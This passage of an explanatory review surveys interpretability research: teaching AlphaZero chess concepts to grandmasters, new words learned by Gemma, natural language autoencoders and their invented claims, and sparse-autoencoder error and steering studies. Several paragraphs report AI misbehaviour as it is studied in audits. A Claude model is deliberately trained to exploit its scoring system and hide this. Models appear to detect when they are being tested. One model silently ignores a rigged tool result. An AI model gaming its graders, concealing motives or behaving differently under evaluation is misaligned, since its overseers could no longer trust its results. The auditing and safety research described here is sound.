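They also wanted concepts that were new to people. They recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. Then they tried to rebuild each concept from k of the human directions and from k of AlphaZero's:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

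The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. This test compares games, not players' knowledge, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass it.

The participants were four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no description of the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

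In one puzzle, a grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The grandmaster afterwards called the idea "clever". This player had missed all four of the initial puzzles on the concept, then solved two of the four new ones.

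All four players improved, from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. The percentages fit tests of only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the players got five, three, two and one more right than before. The teaching failed for at least one concept, which involved playing for space with fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

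Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no control group. Nobody tested whether they would have improved as much after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. They may have learned something general about how AlphaZero plays, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Still, Kim says coaches can spend months teaching players this strong one new thing, so any real improvement in so short a time would be remarkable.

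The grandmasters also learned without anyone naming the concepts. The researchers could relate the bishop concept to known ideas, such as gaining space, but had no word for it. If the players did learn it, they learned to act on an unreadable direction without necessarily being able to say what it stands for.

### New words for language models

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) took the idea of a shared vocabulary literally in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by adding a new word to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers trained only the new word's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training data paired requests containing the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with responses that had some property, such as being one sentence long. After training,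 including the word in a request led the model to give responses with that property.

They did this for seven properties, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On new questions, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. Although it had seen only examples of their use, it described wrong-answer responses as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question". Since a model can easily make up such descriptions, the researchers tested them by putting them into requests in place of the new words. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single synonyms closed 39%. For a word that made the model say "like" very often, the description closed only 32%, although the word had worked perfectly.

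Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms for the one-sentence word, which would have been hard for any human to guess. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than three ingredients and the instruction "Repeat". The word also cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

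"Lack" passes their test but is a poor translation, because the test shows that two expressions affect a model similarly, while a translation must also tell a human reader something. Most of the new words stood for concepts that people had chosen, so they carried meaning from people to the machine and not the other way. The word that came closest to expressing a machine's own concept stood for responses to which a stronger model would assign higher probability. A person could use that word to ask for such responses without being able to say what they have in common.

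### Describing activations in plain English

Verbalisers describe activations in ordinary language, so they need no new words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that allows a close match and adjusts the reconstructor to make closer ones, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions of the activations.

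The measure of success is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the text gives 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to make sense, and in early experiments some of the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. Later in training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from this style.

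The most impressive case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the message obviously pointed to it. This led the team to suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their responses had been left in the original language. They later found examples of this.

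In another case, the team gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how features affect the output, supported this account.

The team can also edit a description and check whether the model's output changes. When the model was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions of the text, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

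### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Opus 4.6 descriptions against the passages the model had been reading. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the passages supported 64% of the claims about general themes, 28% about particular people or things, and 24% about details. The other claims were invented or mistaken, though most were still related to the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

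*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported by the passage or contradicted it. The descriptions still carried enough information for a language model that saw nothing else to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

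One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames end much like Grizzell, which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

In principle, a description of an activation can be entirely false and still let the reconstructor rebuild the activation perfectly. Suppose the verbaliser writes "cats" whenever the activation concerns dogs, and "dogs" whenever it concerns cats. The reconstructor will learn to swap them back, and the score will not drop.

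*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers trained one NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the usual way and another on summaries that Claude had filled with falsehoods. By the end, the normal NLA scored 0.70 and the other 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as it was trained for rebuilding. But the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for much of the rebuilding.

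Lek and colleagues also found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as rebuilding improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly constant, so better rebuilding did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

These rates don't exactly measure how often a translation is false, because the judges compared each claim with the passage and not with the activation. When the verbaliser mentioned Russian before the message gave any reason to, the claim had no support in the text but was the most useful part of the description. An invented surname is probably just an error, but a checker who has only the passage can't always tell these two kinds of unsupported claim apart.

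Directly rewarding accuracy helps to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true claims about the passage and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that a similar reward raised the score by changing which sentences counted towards it, without making the text more faithful to the facts.

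### Descriptions as hypotheses

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these descriptions have a more basic problem than invented details. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. A reader would want to know the part about softening bad news, but it could be false without affecting the score. Accuracy training like Bazzani and Mossing's doesn't solve this, because it checks claims about the passage, not claims about what the model is doing.

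The verbaliser is itself a network that nobody can read. Its output could also include inferences that go beyond the activation, and its developers can't trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it.

The developers answer that a description can be useful before anyone knows whether it is true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises people to read the descriptions for general themes and to check anything important by other means. In the Russian case, for example, the evidence that finally mattered was the faulty training data, which anyone could have recognised without trusting the verbaliser. If the guess had been wrong, the team would have lost only the time spent searching.

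A test with a deliberately misaligned model gives some idea of how useful such guesses are. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI auditors then tried to find the motive behind its odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. When the auditors had no access to the training data, using an NLA raised their success rate from less than 3% to 12–15%, so most attempts still failed.

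An omission matters more than a false lead. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on a later layer of the same model, the descriptions never mentioned the scoring system. An auditor who read only those descriptions might have concluded there was nothing to find. Verbalisers are therefore better suited to raising suspicions about a model than to ruling them out.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal things that a model can't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a piece of prose was written, the writer's native language, or a blogger's age. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a model like that would have needed the verbaliser less. Longer training also made some results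 worse, including those for dating prose. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs didn't help predict how changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld object that checking by other means works best where people least need it. For a hidden motive in a real model, there may be no known answer to check against. In Anthropic's work on whether models realise that they are being tested, for example, descriptions suggested such awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, against less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The figure generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same results would appear if the activation only registered that a prompt looked artificial and the model had no belief about being tested.

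This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but it weakens the measurement less. A developer who wants tests to resemble real use has reason to worry if something in the model responds differently to tests and real use, whatever it is called. The translation then serves as a signal, and the developer can rely on it only to the extent that it keeps tracking that difference.

### Whether people will always be able to follow

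The physicist Matthew Schwartz doubts that translation or teaching can succeed for long. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), he discusses networks that recognise top quarks, very short-lived particles, from the debris they leave behind. Physicists traditionally look for particular signs in the debris, such as evidence of a W boson, another particle. Networks trained on simulated data do significantly better. Physicists can extract a few quantities they understand from such a network, but the full network always outperforms those quantities. Schwartz thinks the network's power lies in the part these quantities leave out, and he expects that part to grow.

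Mario Krenn and colleagues hold that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person. Schwartz replies that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat. He supports the analogy by comparing the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses in animal brains, and he predicts that the models will soon be far ahead.

A count of connections doesn't show what a creature can learn, which weakens the comparison with the cat. With writing, computers and teachers, people have often learned to use ideas that nobody could have held in mind unaided. His point about the remainder is harder to answer. The neutrino network described earlier is a small example, since a probe on all its internal numbers predicted errors that no single readable feature did. NLAs leave a remainder too, because a score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the reconstructor can't recover 20–40%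 of the variation in the activations from the text. Some of that may be noise, but nobody knows how much.

The chess study doesn't settle whether unreadable quantities can be translated or taught, because the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn quickly from examples and did not try to teach the grandmasters the rest of what AlphaZero had learned. Even on the selected concepts, the most successful player chose AlphaZero's move in 58% of the new puzzles after studying its continuations.

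## How much of what a network computes is unreadable

The four views differ partly over a question of fact, which is whether people could read nearly everything important in a network, given enough work. The less someone expects people to be able to read, the more reason they have to use tools that run on unreadable numbers rather than wait for a translation. Researchers have made relevant measurements, mostly in language models with fewer than ten billion parameters, but none yields a reliable percentage.

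### What people expect to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the most hopeful expectation the principle of explanatory optimism. The principle is that people, given enough time and aids such as notes and computers, can understand everything important to the behaviour of a network that has learned to generalise, or most of it in the principle's weak form. Some of a machine's concepts may be new to people, who could still learn them from a good explanation. Others, if they exist, would be "alien concepts", which nobody could ever put into human terms.

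Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they don't argue that it is. They note that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and suggest that any mind that can explain things may likewise be able to follow any other mind of the same "explanatory complexity class". They don't define these classes, which makes the principle hard to refute, since a defender could always assign a machine we can't understand to a higher class. The comparison also offers limited encouragement, because a slow computer may need centuries to simulate a fast one.

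If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is true, people already have most of the concepts a network will use, or would easily recognise them, which is a reason for optimism. Explanatory optimism could be true even if the hypothesis is false, since a network might use strange concepts that people could learn with effort.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected readability to fall, rise and then fall again as models improve. evhub (2019) described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him, and warned that the account was an interpretation. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. The concepts become clearer as models improve further. Olah's example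 was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, which is older and weaker. He guessed that this trend would continue up to about human level, and that concepts would then stay crisp but become "quite alien".

Two image classifiers are weak evidence for a curve with several bends. The easy stretch at the beginning also seems to be short, because ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. evhub suspects that the fall at the end reflects only the limits of an unaided human reader, and that a person with AI assistance might still be able to read such networks.

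### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Most attempts to measure the unreadable part start with an SAE's error. If an SAE rebuilds the activation (2, −1, 0.5) as (1.8, −1, 0.1), the error is the difference, (0.2, 0, 0.4). The errors over many activations are combined into the same kind of score used for natural language autoencoders, where 1 means perfect rebuilding and 0 means doing no better than using the mean activation every time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a standard SAE for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.85 with about 160 features active at a time.

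The score depends heavily on how researchers calculate it, which is one reason not to conclude that 15% of the layer is unreadable. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses a version of the formula that doesn't subtract the mean activation. Suppose the mean has a squared length of 99 and the activations' squared distance from it averages 1. An SAE that always returned the mean would then score 0 by the usual formula and 0.99 by this version.

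The score also depends on which words are measured. A few words, including the first in every text, produce activations 10 to 100 times as long as the rest. Because the formula squares lengths, one activation 100 times as long can count for as much as 10,000 ordinary ones. In layers 6 to 15 of the model Qwen3-8B, fewer than one word in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error, so the study excluded these words from its scores.

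A more useful question is whether the missing part affects what the model does. To find out, researchers put the SAE's output in place of the original activation and let the remaining layers finish the calculation, a procedure that *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes. If the predictions hardly change, the error contained little that mattered for those texts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use a common way to score the result:

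loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE's output − normal loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss).

"Loss with zeros" is the loss when researchers replace the whole activation with zeros, which usually wrecks the model, so the comparison is lenient. If the normal loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12, the score is 0.98. But in the usual units, a rise of 0.2 means the model gives the correct next word about 18% less probability (as a geometric average). A model that much worse at prediction may well have lost something people care about.

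### What the error consists of

In 2024 a team at OpenAI found that the error shrank as SAEs grew, but apparently towards a floor above zero, not to zero as many researchers had hoped when SAEs were new. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) then examined the error itself in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

They collected about 247,000 activations and tried to predict each error from the activation with a linear regression, which uses only weighted sums. The regression predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of its size, that is, how large the error would be for a given word. The results ranged across SAEs from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the size. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same words as smaller ones.

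Suppose a model has a direction for texts about chess, but the SAE has no feature for it. Whenever the text is about chess, the part of the activation along that direction ends up in the error, and a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover it. So if the SAE lacks ordinary features that a longer list might include, we would expect its error to be linearly predictable.

The unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers while the SAEs grew by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on this part and got features that were harder to interpret than those from the predictable part. When they put the original SAE's output into the model, both parts of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part can't be dismissed as having no effect on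 the model.

The part of a network's activity that an SAE leaves unexplained doesn't have to consist of strange concepts, either. An SAE can find the right features and still misjudge their strengths, which adds an error that was never in the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes such fitting errors from structure that doesn't suit a sparse list of directions, and treats the cause of the error floor as unresolved. It also notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

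O'Neill and colleagues found that an SAE's error depends on the text it was trained on. They trained SAEs on about 50 million words and word fragments of medical text instead of a broad mixture. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models, and left less error that a linear regression could predict. Some of the new features had plain medical meanings, such as infectious mononucleosis. A general-purpose SAE has a limited number of features and must use them for more common things, so a doctor could understand part of what it leaves out. A medical SAE would presumably do worse on other subjects.

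The error can also grow when the input is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studied a small GPT-2-style model and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that inputs unlike the training data needed more features to describe them and often had larger errors. A score from ordinary text may therefore overstate how well the features describe the inputs that worry people.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the "most" in weak explanatory optimism could refer to variance explained. This would be a poor choice for safety, because a feature that is active on one word in a million adds almost nothing to the variance, even if it makes the model do something disastrous whenever it is active. An SAE could miss that feature and still score 0.999 on variance explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also stress that people can interpret a network only to a certain precision, and that what counts as precise depends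 on their purpose.

### Features that are almost always active

The dense features that Sun and colleagues traced to the model itself show that some of the variance an SAE explains is also unreadable. Some track position in a text, and others regulate entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word.

Some of the entropy features affect the model's output even though they look meaningless. The texts that activate them have no obvious theme, and their directions have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. But when Sun and colleagues removed these directions one at a time, removing some of them changed the entropy of the predictions much more than removing randomly chosen ones did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales the activation before the output, which suggests that the model uses that step to adjust its confidence. In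 the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 40% of the dense features had directions like these, though some had hardly any effect on entropy. Someone who only read the texts that activate a feature, as most automatic labelling does, would probably have dismissed all of them as meaningless.

Another class of features may have no fixed meaning. These features stay active over long stretches of text and often come in opposite pairs. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with one feature of a pair, the continuation tended to move towards the topic the feature had marked in that text. They then used a language model to judge which of the two features each continuation fitted. For the pairs that worked best, the verdict was uncertain in only 2–5% of cases when the judge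 was given examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

One interpretation is that such a pair tracks which topic is current, whatever that topic is. People can understand that role, but no list of topics would describe it. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the features represent some abstract property that nobody has a word for.

They left more than half of the dense features unexplained, and they worked mainly on one small model. Their successes are a good reason not to take the lack of a visible pattern as proof that a feature is noise. But the same effort might not explain the remaining features, since researchers probably explain the easiest ones first.

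### Readable labels on random networks

People can also overestimate how much of a network is readable, by counting every feature with a convincing label as something they understand about it. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs for Pythia models with random parameters also produce such features. The reconstruction score can likewise fail to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), SAEs for the smallest Pythia model explained about the same share of variance whether or not the model had been trained.

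In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best type recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction even when most of the features it finds are wrong. However, the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones.

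For real activations, the researchers built SAEs with random parts. In the version that did best, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. Given labels for this SAE's features, a language model could tell which passages activated them with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. One label was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The restricted SAE did as well as the fully trained one at changing a single fact in the network's output while leaving related facts alone (0.73 against 0.72).

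These figures are a little less damning than they sound, because 37 degrees still allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is plenty to pick out something specific. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. When they instead fixed what activates each feature, only about 30% of the features got label scores above 0.7. So the usual tests detect learning to some extent, but not reliably. The researchers call their results a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

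A label describes what a feature responds to, which is only part of the evidence needed to show that the network represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and inserting the wrong information must be able to make the network err in the expected way. A good label supports the first condition at most. The kindness feature might meet all three, but its label can't show whether it does.

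Heap and colleagues did find a difference that label scores don't capture. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as they would if they represented something more abstract. Features in the random networks showed no such trend. This is fairly good evidence that training creates abstract features, though a feature that responds to many different words might just be picking up an unrelated mix of words. The gap between trained and random networks is clearer for board games. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. They suggest that chess gives a random network less ready-made structure to pass on, because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not be rare, whereas most concepts in ordinary text are.

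### Whether different networks arrive at the same concepts

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training should learn the same concepts, and people should recognise those concepts. Barez and colleagues count two related ideas among the field's core hypotheses. Universality is the idea that different networks learn the same features. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks become more alike as they improve, because they all model the same world.

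Some evidence supports this. Researchers have found the same kinds of edge detector in many image classifiers. CLIP, an OpenAI network that connects pictures with text, has a unit that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Trained networks can also predict some of the activity in human brains, which suggests that the two have something in common.

Networks can resemble each other even if they have learned nothing. Two language models given the same text will both have features tied to particular words, because even random networks have such features. A fair test of convergence would measure whether trained networks resemble each other more than random ones do, and whether they share features that random networks lack.

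Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same model and the same data can learn substantially different features if they start from different random values. Different feature lists from two networks therefore don't show that the networks have different concepts, because the SAEs may have divided the same activations in different ways.

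Networks can agree with each other but not with people, and this is the most awkward evidence for the hypothesis. In 2019, researchers at MIT altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mistake a dog, for example, for a cat. They labelled each altered picture with the mistaken answer and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about what is in a picture. Networks of other designs could also learn from these patterns.

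Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that these classifiers were weak, which would put them in the muddled stretch of Olah's curve, and that they had learned from still pictures, whereas people see a moving world in three dimensions. Better models might rely less on such patterns. But the patterns did help to predict the right answer on new photographs, so a network that uses them isn't simply confused. Convergence between networks is evidence that they have found something in the data, but showing that it is a human concept requires a separate comparison with people.

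### What is known about larger models

There is less evidence for the largest models, partly because few outsiders can study their activations. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The model could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. London boroughs are easy to understand, so at least some of what SAEs miss in a large model is ordinary knowledge.

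Verbaliser scores on the Claude models don't measure the readable share either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that almost entirely false descriptions can score nearly as well as ordinary ones. The information missing from the text could include alien concepts, familiar details that didn't fit into a few paragraphs, or noise.

Nobody could check Olah's guess about what happens beyond human level in 2019. Models now outperform people in some fields, so researchers could compare how readable a model's features are where it is better than any expert and where it is not. Most of these studies report averages over ordinary text, which can't be used to make that comparison. Both an alien concept and a familiar one that the SAE had split into awkward pieces would appear in those averages as unexplained variance or as a poorly labelled feature. To tell the two apart, someone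 would have to try to learn the concept, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's, and failure might only mean that the teaching was bad.

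## Whether readable features steer a model better than unreadable ones

The engineer who steered the medical chatbot built a direction from examples of the behaviour they wanted, so they knew its purpose even though nobody could have said what its thousands of weights meant. SAE features aren't built to produce a chosen behaviour, and people usually pick one to steer with by reading its label. That makes sense only if features with good labels are also good at producing what the labels describe. Readable features had no general advantage over plain probes for prediction, but steering is a different task and has to be tested separately.

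### Ninety sparse autoencoders compared

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs to test whether the more readable ones steer better. They used three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 features active at a time to about 820. Each SAE had about 16,000 features. They scored each SAE on readability and on steering, averaging both scores over 100 of its features.

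To measure a feature's readability, a language model describes the feature from 15 passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages will activate it too. The score is the share of the 14 it classifies correctly. Ten of the 14 are random passages. If the feature is inactive in all ten, a model that predicted no activation in any passage would still score 71%, so a useless description can score fairly well.

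The steering score comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. The researchers steer the model with a feature while it responds to an ordinary instruction. Another language model then rates the response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three things: whether it contains the concept in the feature's description, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings,

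3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a fluent and relevant response that never mentions the concept gets 0. For each feature, Wang and colleagues tried six strengths on five instructions, and scored the best strength on five others.

The average scores for the three models were only 0.133, 0.171 and 0.142 out of 2. A single response can't score between 0 and 1, so at least 83% of each model's responses must have failed completely on at least one rating. The study therefore mostly compares SAEs that all steer poorly and differ only slightly in how well they steer.

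Wang and colleagues compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs to see whether the more readable one also steered better. It did in about 65% of pairs (95% confidence interval 58% to 71%), compared with the 50% expected if readability made no difference. These percentages ignore ties and come from the paper's rank correlation of 0.298 (0.159 to 0.419), which is the share of pairs in which the more readable SAE steered better minus the share in which it didn't.

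The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs:

| Features active at a time | Rank correlation | Share of pairs in which the more readable SAE steered better |
|---|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| about 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| about 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| about 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| about 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| about 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row is based on only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The six correlations average 0.17, with an interval that just includes zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparsity itself, if sparser SAEs are both easier to read and better at steering. The correlation also varied with the design of the SAE, and was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four designs and −0.20 for the fifth.

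### Choosing features by how much they change the output

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features hardly steer the model at all, regardless of their labels, so they looked for a way to identify those that do. They gave the model the opening "From my experience," and recorded the probability of its most likely next word. Then they amplified a single feature and recorded the probability again. They measured confidence as the negative logarithm of this probability, so a rise from 50% to 90% lowers the measure from 0.69 to 0.11. They ranked features by the size of the change in this measure, in either direction, without considering what activates a feature or which word becomes more likely.

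With features selected this way, the average steering scores rose to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the best earlier rule, which also selects features by their effect on the output. The improvements are smaller when calculated from the average scores they give for the two rules, at 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52% may be an average of the percentage improvements for individual SAEs, which can differ a lot from the percentage change in the average score.

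There are other reasons to be careful with this result. For each SAE, the researchers formed several groups of high-ranking features, some with only a handful of members, and kept the group that steered best. The best of several small groups will look good partly by luck. Also, although the ranking ignores meaning, the steering score used to choose the group depends on the labels, so the procedure as a whole still takes meaning into account.

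Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's readability and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. They conclude that for the most effective features readability is "at best irrelevant", but the correlation doesn't measure how well each SAE steered after selection. Suppose that a readable SAE scores 0.2, a less readable one scores 0.1, and selection doubles both scores. They gain the same percentage, but the readable SAE still steers twice as well. The result shows that readable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, but not whether they keep their modest lead.

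### Why the study can't test features without names

Every feature in the study had a label, and the steering score measures whether the labelled concept appears in the response. A feature labelled "chemical compounds" would score close to zero even if amplifying it reliably made responses shorter and clearer. An unlabelled feature couldn't be scored, because the judge would have no concept to look for.

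This probably favors readable features, since an accurate label is more likely to match the feature's effect. But some vague labels are easy to satisfy. One label in the study, "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", would fit almost any technical text. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

The study also compares whole SAEs rather than individual features. An SAE could have high average readability even if its best features for steering were among its least readable. So the study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that SAEs with more readable features steer only somewhat better in models of up to nine billion parameters. It doesn't show that features nobody can name would help someone who wants a particular result.

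Better labels can improve the steering score considerably. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features for Gemma 2 with tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", it got that label. They discarded features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better.

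Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels, the feature selection and the choice of steering strength together, so the overall result doesn't show how much the labels contributed. But they report that features chosen only for how well they matched a tag were surprisingly good at producing the tagged concept. They also found signs that less sparse SAEs can steer well, contrary to the pattern in Wang and colleagues' results.

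Labels also save time. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, recommends written descriptions as a quick way to find candidate features for steering. In its other method, which needs no descriptions, the developer collects examples with and without the desired property and looks for features that are more active on the examples with it. Either method gives only a shortlist of features, which someone still has to test.

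### Labels that misdescribe features

Most labels describe what activates a feature, but steering depends on how the feature changes the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined both in Llama 3.1 8B to see whether steering results that Anthropic had published for a Claude model could be reproduced in a public model. They reproduced some of them. For example, amplifying a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

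Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin", apparently because it detects the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but affected the model's output differently.

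These features are readable. "Contains the letters 'coff'" is a clear description, and the steering experiment helped to confirm it. The automatic label was wrong, which is a different problem from SAEs producing convincing labels for random networks. Ronge and colleagues suggest judging features by how they steer instead of by their descriptions. They chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are.

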